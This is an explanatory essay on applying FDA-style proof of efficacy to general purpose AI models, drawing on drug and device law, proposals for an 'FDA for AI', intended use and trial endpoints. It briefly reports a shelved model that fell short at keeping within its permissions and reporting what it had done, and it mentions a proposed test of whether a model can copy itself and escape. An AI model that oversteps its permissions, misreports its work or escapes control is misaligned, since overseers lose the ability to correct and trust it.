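# What proving efficacy before deployment could mean for general purpose AI models

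## What efficacy means and why it is asked of AI models

Efficacy is a product's ability to produce, under trial conditions, the benefit its maker claims. Since 1962, companies have had to prove a new drug's efficacy to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that licenses drugs and medical devices, before selling it in the United States. Device makers face a related requirement that is stricter for some devices than for others. Companies that release general purpose AI models, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, face no such requirement. Some lawyers, research institutes and officials have proposed vetting AI models roughly as the FDA vets drugs, though most of them had in mind proof that a model is safe rather than proof that it benefits its users.

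### Safety, efficacy and effectiveness

American drug companies once sold citrus bioflavonoids, compounds found in the fruit, as a treatment for bleeding from fragile capillaries. The FDA had approved such products when it reviewed drugs only for safety. According to a 1973 U.S. Supreme Court opinion, one of the expert panels that later reviewed the evidence found no proof that the products worked for any medical use. The manufacturer that went to court had submitted no controlled studies to the FDA.

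That finding did not mean the compounds were dangerous. Safety concerns what harm a product does and whether that harm is tolerable, while efficacy concerns the promised benefit. Suppose specialists ran a trial of the capsules in which they picked patients with one clearly diagnosed condition, nurses checked that everyone took the capsules, and the treated patients bled less than a similar group on dummy capsules. The product would then have efficacy. The trial would not establish effectiveness, which is the benefit in ordinary use, because ordinary doctors would also give the capsules to patients with other illnesses or the wrong diagnosis, and many of those patients would forget every second dose.

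(The FDA itself uses the words a little differently. In the FDA's *Providing Clinical Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (1998), a guidance for drug makers, "efficacy" refers to the findings of a well-controlled trial and "effectiveness" to the agency's verdict, which rests on those findings and other data. US device law also has "effectiveness" in its legal standard. So an American lawyer who calls a drug effective usually means that it passed, and may know little about how it fares in ordinary practice.)

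### What Congress added in 1962

Between 1938 and 1962, a drug maker had to show only that its drug was safe. According to the FDA, the push to require proof of efficacy as well began with congressional concern about misleading and unsupported claims for expensive drugs, and two years of hearings followed. The FDA's history of drug trials attributes the 1962 law's passage to a worldwide disaster in 1961 involving thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. Thalidomide is an odd reason for an efficacy requirement, because the drug was unsafe and proof that it helped people sleep would not have prevented the harm.

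The 1962 amendments direct the FDA to refuse a drug, or withdraw an earlier approval, if there is no "substantial evidence" that the drug is effective for its intended use, as a 1973 Supreme Court opinion on FindLaw explains. Congress also required the agency to review the effectiveness of drugs it had approved for safety alone since 1938, which the FDA lists among the law's main effects. This was a large task because companies had filed 13,000 applications by 1962, according to the FDA's *Part III Drugs and Foods Under 1938 Act and Its Amendments*. Bioflavonoids were among the drugs that lost approval.

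The statute defines "substantial evidence", and the FDA quotes the definition in its 1998 guidance. Such evidence consists of "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts, from which such experts could fairly conclude that a drug, taken as its label directs, "will have the effect it purports or is represented to have". The FDA therefore has to decide only whether the drug does what its maker claims on the label, for the patients and at the doses named there, not whether it is good for people in general.

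A trial is adequate and well controlled if it can separate the drug's effect from everything else that might make patients look better, such as natural recovery, the placebo effect or hopeful observers. As the law firm Arnold & Porter summarizes in *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), the regulations call for a clear protocol, a suitable control group, methods of choosing and assigning patients that limit bias, precautions against bias among patients and observers, a well-defined and reliable measure of response, and a sound analysis.

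Congress wrote "investigations", in the plural, and the FDA long took this to mean at least two trials, each convincing on its own. One reason is that, at the usual level of statistical significance, a useless drug has one chance in forty of looking effective in a single trial. Companies run hundreds of trials a year, and if 400 of those trials tested useless drugs, about ten would succeed by luck. A useless drug would look effective in both of two independent trials only about once in 1,600 attempts. A second trial elsewhere also guards against unnoticed biases, peculiarities of a single hospital and occasional fraud.

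That rule has since loosened. A 1997 law clarified that the FDA may accept one trial together with confirmatory evidence, such as data on the drug's mechanism or on related drugs. Prasad and Makary (2026), writing as members of the agency's leadership, argued in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that this should be the normal route, and the FDA followed with a draft guidance in June 2026. According to Arnold & Porter, the agency warned in the draft that the usual threshold may be too lax for a drug that looked unlikely to work before the trial. Suppose that only 20 of 400 drugs on trial work, and that each trial has a 90% chance of detecting a working drug and a 2.5% chance of passing an ineffective one. The 400 trials would yield 18 true successes and nine or ten false ones, so about a third of the "proven" drugs would not work.

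### Three routes for medical devices

Medical devices, a category that takes in a good deal of software, mostly reach the American market by one of three routes.

Premarket approval is for the riskiest devices, which the FDA puts in Class III. The maker must supply valid scientific evidence giving "reasonable assurance" that the device is safe and effective for its intended use.

The De Novo route is for low- or moderate-risk devices of a new kind, with no predecessor on the market. It also requires reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, but that assurance may come from general controls. These are rules that apply to devices generally, such as those on manufacturing quality and reporting. Where they are not enough, special controls for that type of device supplement them.

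The third route, 510(k) clearance, is named after a section of the statute. The maker must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. The two devices must have the same intended use. If their technological characteristics differ, the maker must also show that the differences raise no new kinds of question about safety and effectiveness, and that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Makers usually show equivalence without a trial in patients.

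Some of these standards cost a company much more to meet than others, but all three depend on a written statement of what the device is for.

### General purpose models and the tests they go through

A general purpose model is an AI model that a company offers for an open-ended range of tasks. *Safe before sale* (2023), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, uses the slightly older term "foundation model" for an AI system capable of a range of general tasks, such as writing text, manipulating images and generating audio. People use such models directly, through a chat assistant, and other firms build products on them, such as a tutor or a tool for drafting contracts. The company that trained the model chose few of these uses and may not know about many of them.

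Developers test their models before release, and much of this testing relies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, such as a few hundred mathematics problems or programming jobs, on which an AI system is scored without any real user taking part. Some benchmarks measure capability, meaning what the model can do if asked. Other tests check whether the model could help someone attack a computer network or make a weapon, or whether it oversteps the permissions people have given it. Governments also test models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing centre within the US Commerce Department, had completed more than 40 model evaluations by May 2026, some of them on models that had not yet been released, according to *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (Goldman, 2026).

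OpenAI shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in the autumn of 2026 because of such tests. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 (2026) reports in *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* that, according to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, the model had become better at sustained work on hard tasks but still had shortcomings in keeping within its permissions and reporting what it had done. The tests assessed capability and danger, not whether people who used the model would have ended up with better contracts or exam results. Some companies do study such benefits, but nothing requires them to have an answer before release.

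### The proposals for an "FDA for AI"

The idea of borrowing from the FDA is older than ChatGPT. In "An FDA for Algorithms" (2017), the American lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a federal agency that would approve certain complex and dangerous algorithms before sale, once their makers had shown them to be safe and effective for their intended use. Tutt thought the comparison apt because complex drugs resemble black-box algorithms, whose workings are hard to inspect, and because the FDA had already lived through the sort of crisis that dangerous algorithms might cause. (The passage is among those in the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), which has a useful collection of such proposals.)

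By 2023 the discussion had shifted to general purpose models and their dangers. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked a US Senate subcommittee for an agency that would license AI efforts above a certain scale of capability. One test he suggested was whether a model can copy itself and escape. Markus Anderljung and colleagues proposed a government licence for wide deployment of the most capable models. That December, after interviewing 20 experts, the Ada Lovelace Institute developed the analogy with the FDA in more detail. It recommended an approval gate for the foundation model itself, with the burden of proof on the developer, and a second gate for applications in high-risk areas. It judged the models' risks to be similar to or greater than those of Class III medical devices. It also acknowledged that medical devices, unlike these models, are not general purpose, so the FDA mostly judges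 safety and efficacy in narrow contexts.

The AI Now Institute, an American research group, also examined FDA-style regulation in August 2024 but reached different conclusions. It took no position on whether AI needs a new agency. It argued that FDA-style checks fit best at the level of the application, where a product has a definite use, and face possibly intractable problems at the level of the base model. It also argued that policymakers had neglected the efficacy half of the FDA's example, concentrating on harm and doing much less to challenge the premise that AI products work. Without evidence of specific benefits, it wrote, no one can say whether the benefits outweigh the harms. It thought that asking for such evidence might be "an existential challenge" to some uses of AI. Critics of approval regimes, such as Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, expected them to bring technological stagnation.

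The White House took up the comparison in May 2026, a month after the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with a strong ability to find and exploit security holes in software. Goldman reported that on May 6 Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, told Fox Business that the administration was studying an order under which such models would be released only "after they've been proven safe — just like an FDA drug". The technology industry and other parts of the White House resisted the idea, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. *Trump killed his own AI order* (O'Brien, 2026) recounts that President Trump then called off a signing planned for May 21, telling reporters that he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China, and signed an order without ceremony on June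 2.

The order he signed, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is very different from drug approval. Officials are to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities and set a threshold. Developers of models above it may voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before those models go to other trusted partners. (O'Brien describes this period as coming before public release, but the text of the order refers to partners.) The order also states that the section does not authorise any mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The draft that Trump refused to sign in May had the same exclusion, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, so the "FDA for AI" had already been ruled out by then.

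Later steps have also dealt only with safety. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord with the White House on September 29 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). In December the six agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the year, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*).

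Some people still want testing or approval before release to be mandatory. *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) covers an October call for an approval system like the FDA's from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI. In remarks reported by IT之家, Hinton said that drug makers spend something like a billion dollars convincing the FDA, and that AI companies should face at least a comparable requirement to prove to a regulator, before release, that their products are safe. On December 4 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, published a legislative proposal, the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, which would require independent safety testing before use or deployment. No federal law now requires even a risk evaluation before release.

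Read literally, Hassett and Hinton were asking for the drug law of 1938, which required makers to show only that a drug was safe. There is some sense in requiring only safety, because an evaluator can find out whether a model is able to help break into a power grid without knowing what its customers want it for. The 1962 standard starts from the claim on the label, so an evaluator has to know what the product is for. The panels that rejected the bioflavonoids could judge them because the makers had said what the capsules were supposed to treat. A company that offers one model for homework, legal research, programming and conversation has made either no claim of that kind or thousands of them, and it is unclear whether anyone can define "it works" for a product with no single purpose.

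## Intended use: what a model would have to be effective for

A product's intended use is the purpose its maker offers it for, along with its expected users and conditions of use. Regulators begin there because nobody can test whether a product works without specifying what it is for. For example, laboratories use a blood test to measure Factor VII, a clotting protein, in patients who may have a rare inherited shortage of it. FDA's *General/Specific Intended Use* (1998), a guidance for device makers, describes a manufacturer that wanted to sell such a test as a predictor of stroke in adults without symptoms. The FDA refused to treat this as the same use. The test might measure the protein equally accurately in both groups, but a worrying result in a healthy person could lead to invasive investigations, and researchers had published little on whether the protein predicts strokes.

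A question about efficacy usually becomes testable once it specifies what problem the product addresses, in which people, who uses it and where. "Does the model help with maths?" is too vague to answer, but a researcher could test whether 13-year-olds who have fallen behind in algebra learn more when they work through exercises with the model in a lesson, with a teacher in the room. The result might reverse if the same children used the same model at home the night before their homework was due, because a tired child can get the model to do the exercises.

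(Device lawyers separate the intended use, which is the general purpose, from the "indications for use", which are the particular diseases and patients. The FDA treats some changes of indication as a new intended use, and the stroke claim was one of them.)

### The argument that a model has nothing to prove

The main objection to asking for proof of efficacy from a general purpose model is short:

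1. A product is only ever effective for some use.
2. A company that releases a general purpose model offers it for no particular use.
3. So the model has no efficacy for the company to prove.

The AI Now Institute observed that makers of general purpose systems are much less likely than drug companies to make specific, easily tested claims. It still wanted regulators to make developers explain which problems a system addresses and what benefits it offers.

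The argument depends on the phrase "no particular use", which can mean two things. If it means no use at all, the conclusion follows, but the premise is false, since people pay for subscriptions to these models and companies advertise what they can do. If it means no one use in preference to the others, the premise is roughly true, but it follows only that the model has no *single* efficacy. It may have many, some good and some bad. That is still awkward for a regulator, who can't order a trial for each of ten thousand uses, but regulators have dealt with broad products before without requiring a trial for every use.

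### Lasers and scanners

A surgical laser is a modestly general purpose product. In April 2012 the FDA cleared a diode laser called the Evolve Dual for cutting, vaporising and coagulating soft tissue in general surgery, according to the clearance record republished by Innolitics, a device consultancy. The record includes the removal of tumours and whole organs, but the indication is mainly a list of what the beam does to tissue. Such broad indications are normal for surgical lasers. The FDA defined laser indications mainly by medical specialty and general function in guidance from 1990, and it notes in its *Product Classification* entry for one type of surgical laser that the indication "can be general and/or specific".

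The 1998 guidance lists levels for describing what a treatment device is for, from general to specific. The most general description names only a function, such as "cut". More specific descriptions name a type of tissue, then an organ, then the treatment of a disease (such as removing tumours that have spread to the liver), and finally an effect on patient outcomes. A maker who claims only a general use has little to prove. The Evolve Dual went through 510(k) clearance, so its maker only had to show that it matched a laser already on sale, not that patients recover better after laser surgery than after surgery with a scalpel.

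The FDA's guidance includes past decisions on makers that wanted to move up the ladder, and some of those decisions appear below. "Same use" means that the device could still go through 510(k) clearance. "New use" means that the maker needed premarket approval for the new claim.

| Device | General function | More specific claim | FDA's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound scanner | Evaluate soft tissue | Distinguish small parts such as tendons and nerves | Same use |
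| Ultrasound scanner | Evaluate soft tissue | Help tell benign from malignant breast lumps | New use |
| Carbon dioxide laser | Resurface skin | Remove wrinkles | Same use |
| Excimer laser | Cut and coagulate soft tissue | Reshape the cornea to correct short sight | New use |
| Radiofrequency device | Destroy soft tissue in urology | Treat prostate cancer | New use |
| Vascular catheter | Reach blood vessels | Reach the blood vessels of the brain | Same use |

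(The table makes the FDA look stricter than it was. The agency says that it cleared the vast majority of such requests, and that it picked several of the rare refusals to show the range.)

In each refusal, the specific use raised a question about patients that evidence of the device's general function couldn't answer. A radiofrequency device performs its general function if it kills tissue, but a urologist who treats prostate cancer with it wants to know how the patient is doing, which dead tissue doesn't show. For the excimer laser, the new question was how well people could see, which tests of cutting don't measure. For the scanner, the FDA worried that false reassurance would lead a woman to put off a biopsy.

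So the precedent doesn't refute the first premise. "Cuts soft tissue" is a very unspecific use, but it is still a use, and the laser is effective for it. An AI company could similarly state that its model summarises documents, translates between French and English, or writes programs to a specification. Evaluators could check each of these on a decent sample of documents or programs, and a model that passed would be effective in a definite but limited sense. Developers already test much of this with benchmarks, and a good summary doesn't necessarily lead to a better decision.

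Whether regulators should accept the thin sense depends on a criterion that the FDA lists as "Tool or treatment?". A scalpel is a tool because the surgeon decides what it is for, watches what it does and answers for the result. A lithotripter, which breaks up kidney stones with shock waves from outside the body, is itself the treatment. The same model can be either. A solicitor who has it summarise a lease, and then reads the lease, is using it as a tool. A tenant who asks it whether the landlord can evict them, and acts on the answer, is using it as a treatment, because nobody with training checks the output first. Testing only whether the model performs its function would miss most of what matters to that tenant.

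Another difficulty is judging whether success at one use predicts success at another. A laser that cuts liver will probably cut kidney, because the physics is much the same, but a model that summarises news stories well may do worse on a 300-page contract or a nurse's shorthand. The only way to find out is to test it. The FDA accepted catheters for use in the brain based on extensive clinical experience there, as well as features such as their size and flexibility. A company with a three-week-old model has no such experience for most of the model's uses.

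### A drug for tumours in any organ

Cancer medicine has a more ambitious precedent. Cancer drugs were traditionally tested and licensed organ by organ, so the maker of a bowel cancer drug needed a new trial before selling it for cancer of the womb. On May 23, 2017 the FDA departed from this practice when it approved pembrolizumab, an antibody sold by Merck that helps immune cells attack tumours. Richard Pazdur, then head of the agency's cancer centre, announced it as the first approval to disregard the tumour's site. *Oncology News Burst from FDA* (Pazdur, 2017) lists the exact conditions.

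The eligible tumours share a fault in mismatch repair, the process a cell uses to correct copying errors in its DNA. Tumours with this fault accumulate mutations and so produce many abnormal proteins, which make the tumours easier for the immune system to recognise. Laboratories can test for the fault wherever in the body a tumour grows, so it can serve as a marker.

There was early evidence that the marker, rather than the organ, predicted who would benefit. The *Review of PD-1/PD-L1 Inhibitors in Metastatic dMMR/MSI-H Colorectal Cancer* describes a small trial in which tumours shrank on the drug in four of the ten bowel cancer patients with the marker and in none of the 18 without it. If the marker had made no difference, all four responders would have had it in only about one in a hundred such trials.

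The agency based the approval on 149 patients with 15 types of cancer in five trials without control groups, according to its staff's *FDA approval summary*. Tumours shrank substantially in 39.6% of the patients (95% confidence interval 31.7% to 47.9%) and disappeared in 7%. Of the patients who responded, 78% had a response that lasted at least six months. Six in ten patients had bowel cancer, which left 59 patients across the other 14 types. Some cancers that the approval covers had hardly any patients. A 2026 review, *Evaluating Tissue-Agnostic Approvals in Thoracic and Head and Neck Malignancies*, found that the trial which supplied most of the chest and head-and-neck patients had one person with cancer of the nasopharynx and nobody with non-small-cell lung cancer.

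The FDA was extrapolating from cancers it had data on to cancers it had almost none on, because it had reason to think they would behave alike. The drug later won full approval based on data from 504 patients with more than 30 types of cancer, 33.3% of whom responded. According to *Understanding the Promise and Challenges of Tumor-Agnostic Therapy*, another 2026 review, response rates were fairly similar across most types but ranged from 48.5% for endometrial cancer to 18.2% for pancreatic cancer. The typical time before the disease worsened ranged from 23.4 months for cancer of the small intestine to 4.2 months for pancreatic cancer. The extrapolation mostly held, but pancreatic cancer was an exception that matters to patients who have it.

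Pembrolizumab's 2017 indication is a weak precedent for approving a general purpose model, because it was broad only in the organs it covered. Patients had to have the marker and an advanced tumour that had grown despite earlier treatment. They also had to have no satisfactory alternative, except in bowel cancer, where the indication listed the prior drugs required. This lack of alternatives lowered the standard the drug had to meet.

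Applying this method to a model would require an equivalent of the marker, which would be a feature of tasks that is visible in advance and predicts whether the model will help. One candidate is that the answer lies entirely in a document the user has supplied. Another is that the user can check the answer easily, as a programmer can by running the code. If trials on 15 very different tasks with such a feature all showed a benefit, it would be reasonable to expect a benefit on a sixteenth task with that feature. Both candidates are plausible guesses for now, because neither is supported by an explanation like the biological one for mismatch repair, or by a comparison as stark as four out of ten against none out of 18.

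Both precedents support the premise that efficacy is always for a use. They also show that a use can be broad, as long as someone writes it down and gives a reason to think the cases within it are alike. General purpose models have no written statement of use. The three obvious places to look for one are the company's advertising, the record of what people do with the model, and the products other firms build on it.

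### What the company claims

American advertising law already contains a small efficacy requirement that applies to software. A company that makes a factual claim about how well its product works must have competent and reliable evidence at the time it makes the claim. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, enforces this after the fact, so companies don't have to submit the evidence before sale.

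In April 2025 the FTC accused Workado, a firm that sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, of breaking this rule. Workado had advertised the tool as over 98% accurate for all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude, according to the notice in the Federal Register (2025). The FTC's complaint cited independent testing in which the tool was right 53% of the time on general-purpose content. If half of the texts in that test came from humans, random guessing would have scored about 50%. Workado told customers that it had developed the tool on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that the underlying model had been fitted only to academic writing, so the tool may have worked quite well on student essays.

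The Commission approved a final order on August 28, 2025, by three votes to none (Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* (2025)). Workado may not advertise the effectiveness of any AI detector without competent and reliable evidence, and it must keep that evidence on file. The order appears to be still in force, but President Trump's AI Action Plan directed the FTC to review all its final orders and drop any that unduly burden AI innovation. On December 22, 2025, the agency set aside its order against Rytr, the seller of an AI writing tool (Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*). There is no sign that it has reopened Workado's order, and the cases differ. Workado had published a number that was wrong, while the complaint about Rytr was that customers could write fake reviews with its tool. The FTC now objects to condemning a tool "simply because it potentially could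 be used in a problematic manner" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025)).

Workado's claim was easy to test because it was so specific. The FTC thinks the makers of general purpose models make one very broad claim. On July 1, 2026, it proposed a policy statement on AI accuracy that starts from the premise that AI companies have for years marketed their models, outright or by implication, as designed to give the best and most reliable answer they can (Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026)). The Commission quotes the companies' marketing as evidence. The FTC's announcement (2026) also refers to what companies tell consumers, explicitly and implicitly, about the "effectiveness and suitability of AI systems for various tasks".

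This undercuts the premise that companies offer their models for nothing in particular, but it supports an efficacy requirement less than it might seem to. The FTC is targeting companies that secretly steer their models' answers towards ideological ends. Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026) reports that the agency does not regard hallucinations, the false statements that models make through technical limitations, as deceptive in themselves. So the claim that the agency reads into the marketing concerns what the company was *trying* to build, and a company can sincerely try to build an accurate model that leaves its users no better off. *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026), by the law firm ZwillGen, disputes the FTC's premise itself, arguing that the agency has misunderstood how developers build these systems and what "accurate" means for them. That objection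 seems right at least for the many requests that have no correct answer, such as a wedding speech or a plan for the week.

Advertising can therefore supply an intended use when a company names a task and a number. A promise that an assistant will help people "think" or "create" is too vague to supply much of one, and American law mostly permits such claims.

### What people do with the model

If the company won't say what the model is for, an evaluator can look at how people use it. AI companies hold records of billions of conversations and have begun to publish summaries. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming et al., 2025), a study by OpenAI staff and academic economists, found that just three kinds of request make up nearly 80% of conversations: practical guidance, seeking information and writing. An evaluator could sample real requests, group them, and check whether the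 people in each large group got what they came for.

This is the most promising substitute for a label, but it has serious defects. "Practical guidance" is far too broad to serve as an indication. It covers both recipes and revision plans, and it doesn't specify who is asking, in what circumstances or with what at stake. Splitting the category into uses narrow enough to test brings back the long list. The most common uses also may not be the most important, so whoever designs the trial has to decide how much weight to give a rare use with grave consequences.

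The figures go out of date quickly as well. In the same study, the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to more than 70% in about a year. Usage also differs between companies. Programming is a small part of ChatGPT use, but it is the largest category for Claude in Anthropic's usage reports for 2025. A new model has no users before its release, so an evaluator would have to rely on usage data from its predecessor, but a model with new abilities will attract people who want to use them. In a drug trial, by contrast, the protocol specifies the use to be tested before the trial begins.

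Widespread use also doesn't prove benefit. People bought citrus bioflavonoids, for example, even though the drugs had not been shown to work. An evaluator can use usage records to decide which questions to ask about a model's effectiveness, but needs other evidence to answer them.

### What other firms build on it

A more conservative answer is to assess the efficacy of the finished application instead of the model. A firm that sells a tutor for secondary-school algebra, or a program that drafts leases for landlords, already knows who its customers are and what they are trying to do, so most of the intended use is defined. The AI Now Institute favoured this level for FDA-style checks, and the FDA seems to be moving towards it for medicine. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA took the view in an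 August 2026 discussion paper that a manufacturer must evaluate the finished device rather than the foundation model inside it.

Requiring proof of efficacy only from applications with a stated purpose works for dedicated products. It also avoids the objection that there is nothing to prove, since an algebra tutor has a clear purpose. But the most widely used application of a general purpose model is the chat assistant, which the model's developer usually offers directly. The assistant is a finished product, yet it has as many uses as the model itself. The rule would therefore make a small firm prove that its algebra tutor works, while exempting the company whose chatbot the same pupils use for algebra, either free or for twenty dollars a month.

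### Off-label use and the advantage of silence

People have long used medical products for purposes for which nobody has proved them effective. American doctors lawfully and often prescribe or use approved products for purposes outside their approved labelling, which is called off-label use, and makers generally know about it. Under the federal definition of intended use for devices, a firm does not count as intending a new use solely because it knows that health care providers are prescribing or using its authorised device that way (eCFR, *Meaning of intended uses*, 2021).

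Off-label use is tolerable because the product has already passed testing for at least one purpose, and a trained person decides on the other purpose and answers for the decision. Someone who asks a general chatbot whether their chest pain can wait until Monday has neither protection, since the chatbot has never passed testing for any medical purpose and the patient is the one deciding. The term "off-label" does not fit this use, because the chatbot has no label listing approved uses.

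Under advertising law, a company can largely avoid having to prove efficacy by making no claims, because it needs evidence only for the claims it makes. Device makers still have reasons to name specific uses. The FDA noted in 1998 that manufacturers and physicians want particular uses on the labelling for liability and reimbursement reasons. No insurer reimburses chatbot subscriptions for specific medical uses, so an AI company that named one would have to prove efficacy for that use and would gain little in return.

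Under food and drug law silence is less safe. When the FDA revised its definition of intended use in 2021, one commenter argued that only promotional claims should count as evidence. The agency rejected this in the Federal Register (2021), on the ground that makers could then escape regulation by leaving claims out or by printing untrue ones such as "not for human use". It had plenty of cases to cite. People had sold balloons of laughing gas in the car park of a rock concert without any labelling, and others had sold synthetic marijuana as incense, marked "not for human consumption". The FDA maintains that it may look at any relevant evidence, including a product's design and what customers actually do with it. (The Supreme Court has never settled the point. The four justices whom the FDA quotes in its support were dissenting, and the majority had declined to decide it.)

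A chatbot is harder to classify than laughing gas. The FDA contrasts the gas with honey, which has no therapeutic effect of its own and became a drug in one court case only because the seller claimed it cured various diseases. A product that does act on the body can be a drug even if its seller makes no such claim. A chatbot resembles honey in that its text does not act on the body. But when it tells someone their chest pain is harmless, it does much the same job as a nurse on a telephone line, regardless of its terms of service.

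OpenAI's health service shows how hard it has become to determine intended use. In January 2026 the company opened a health section of ChatGPT, to which users can connect their medical records, and stated that it was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. OpenAI clearly knows that people ask ChatGPT medical questions. Under the FDA's 2021 reasoning, the disclaimer would not settle whether the service is a medical device, and the proviso about doctors would not help, since it covers authorised devices used by health care providers. But OpenAI could fairly reply that people have looked up their symptoms in medical encyclopaedias and search engines for decades without anyone treating those as devices, and that explaining a blood result is not obviously diagnosis.

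Regulators have so far not required developers of general purpose models to specify an intended use. MedTech Dive reported in 2026 that consumer AI tools were multiplying while no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. At an FDA advisory meeting on AI for mental health, experts called for a clearer framework to separate medical devices from general wellness products (Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Guidance from the Digital Health Advisory Committee on AI Considerations*).

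The use can be defined clearly enough to test. "Helps adults at home decide whether a new symptom needs a doctor today" specifies the problem, the people, the user and the setting, so a researcher could design a trial around it. If a company made that claim on its product, the product would probably be a medical device, and the company would then have to show that it works. If the company instead wrote "not intended for diagnosis or treatment", it could, for now, give the same people the same answers without having to show that the product works.

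## Endpoints: what would count as a benefit

An endpoint is the outcome a trial measures to decide whether a product worked. Helping adults at home decide whether a new symptom needs a doctor today is a specific use, but a researcher testing a product for it would still have to choose an endpoint. The researcher could count correct answers, visits to the doctor, days off sick or deaths, and the same product might do well on some and badly on others.

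A clinical endpoint measures how patients feel, function or survive, which matters to them directly. A surrogate endpoint is a substitute that researchers expect to predict one of those outcomes. The FDA approved pembrolizumab based on tumour shrinkage, a surrogate for the longer or better life that patients want. A process endpoint measures how the work gets done, such as the minutes a radiologist spends on each scan.

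In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) sorted 34 registered trials of AI medical devices by their main endpoint. In 28 trials it was diagnostic accuracy or another surrogate, in three it was a process measure, and in three it was an outcome such as death, serious illness or the ability to function. Counting accuracy as a surrogate seems right, because labelling a scan correctly does not by itself make the patient better.

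### Six levels of efficacy

Radiologists faced this question long before AI, because a new scanner can produce sharper pictures without anyone recovering sooner. In *The efficacy of diagnostic imaging*, Fryback and Thornbury (1991) arranged the possible evidence of efficacy in six levels. The table applies them to a scan and to a chatbot that offers the symptom advice above.

| Level | Scan | Symptom adviser |
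|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical quality | Is the picture clear? | Does the model answer fully, and give the same answer when the user rewords the question? |
| 2. Accuracy | Do readers of the picture find disease and clear the healthy? | Does the model recognise which cases need a doctor today? |
| 3. Effect on thinking | Does the doctor revise the diagnosis? | Does the user revise their view of how urgent it is? |
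| 4. Effect on treatment | Does the doctor change the treatment plan? | Does the user go to the doctor, or stay at home, when they would have done the opposite? |
| 5. Patient outcome | Does the patient do better? | Does the user end up healthier? |
| 6. Value to society | Is the benefit worth the cost? | Are the illnesses caught early worth the extra appointments? |

Most benchmarks are at level 2, and a few are at level 1. To see how far that is from level 5, suppose 1,000 adults consult the adviser and 100 of them need a doctor today. On a benchmark of similar cases, the model recognises 95% of the urgent ones and raises a false alarm in 20% of the rest. Of the 100 people who need a doctor, 70 would have gone anyway. The model warns about 28 of the other 30, 14 believe the warning, and ten of those go. Most of the ten could have waited another day without harm, so perhaps two people avoid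 lasting damage.

The model also wrongly reassures three or four of the 70 who would have gone. If two of those stay at home and come to harm, the benefit has disappeared. And if 60 of the 180 people with false alarms book an appointment they would otherwise have skipped, the health service has paid for 60 appointments and got nothing for them. (These numbers are invented, but real ones could easily look like this. A product that works through somebody's decision can lose some of its benefit at each step.)

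Fryback and Thornbury held that success at each level is necessary, but not sufficient, for success at the levels above it. That fits the symptom adviser well but a writing assistant less well, because there is no correct wedding speech and so nothing to measure at level 2. A frightened person may also benefit from a calm explanation that changes neither their opinion nor their plans. The hierarchy is about products that help by supplying information, which covers much but not all of what people use general models for.

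Researchers have since adapted the scheme to AI. *Radiology AI Deployment and Assessment Rubric (RADAR)* adds a seventh level, local efficacy, because software that helps in one hospital may not help in another. Regulators mostly ask for evidence at the lower levels. According to *Beyond Accuracy*, a review of tests for infectious disease, the data that companies submit to the FDA for laboratory tests often concern technical quality and accuracy, and may not satisfy the insurers who decide whether to pay for the tests. An AI developer held to that standard would mostly run benchmarks, as developers already do.

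### Whether a benchmark measures what its name suggests

Construct validity is the degree to which a test score is evidence about the thing the test claims to measure. A benchmark that lacks it hasn't reached level 2. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 53.4% came with some evidence of construct validity. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. One example is a mathematics benchmark built from an exam that forbids calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score is weak evidence of how well a model handles harder arithmetic.

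A test should cover all the important parts of its subject (content validity) and resemble the setting where people will use the system (ecological validity). Two tests of the same ability should rank models in much the same order (convergent validity), while tests of different abilities should agree less (discriminant validity).

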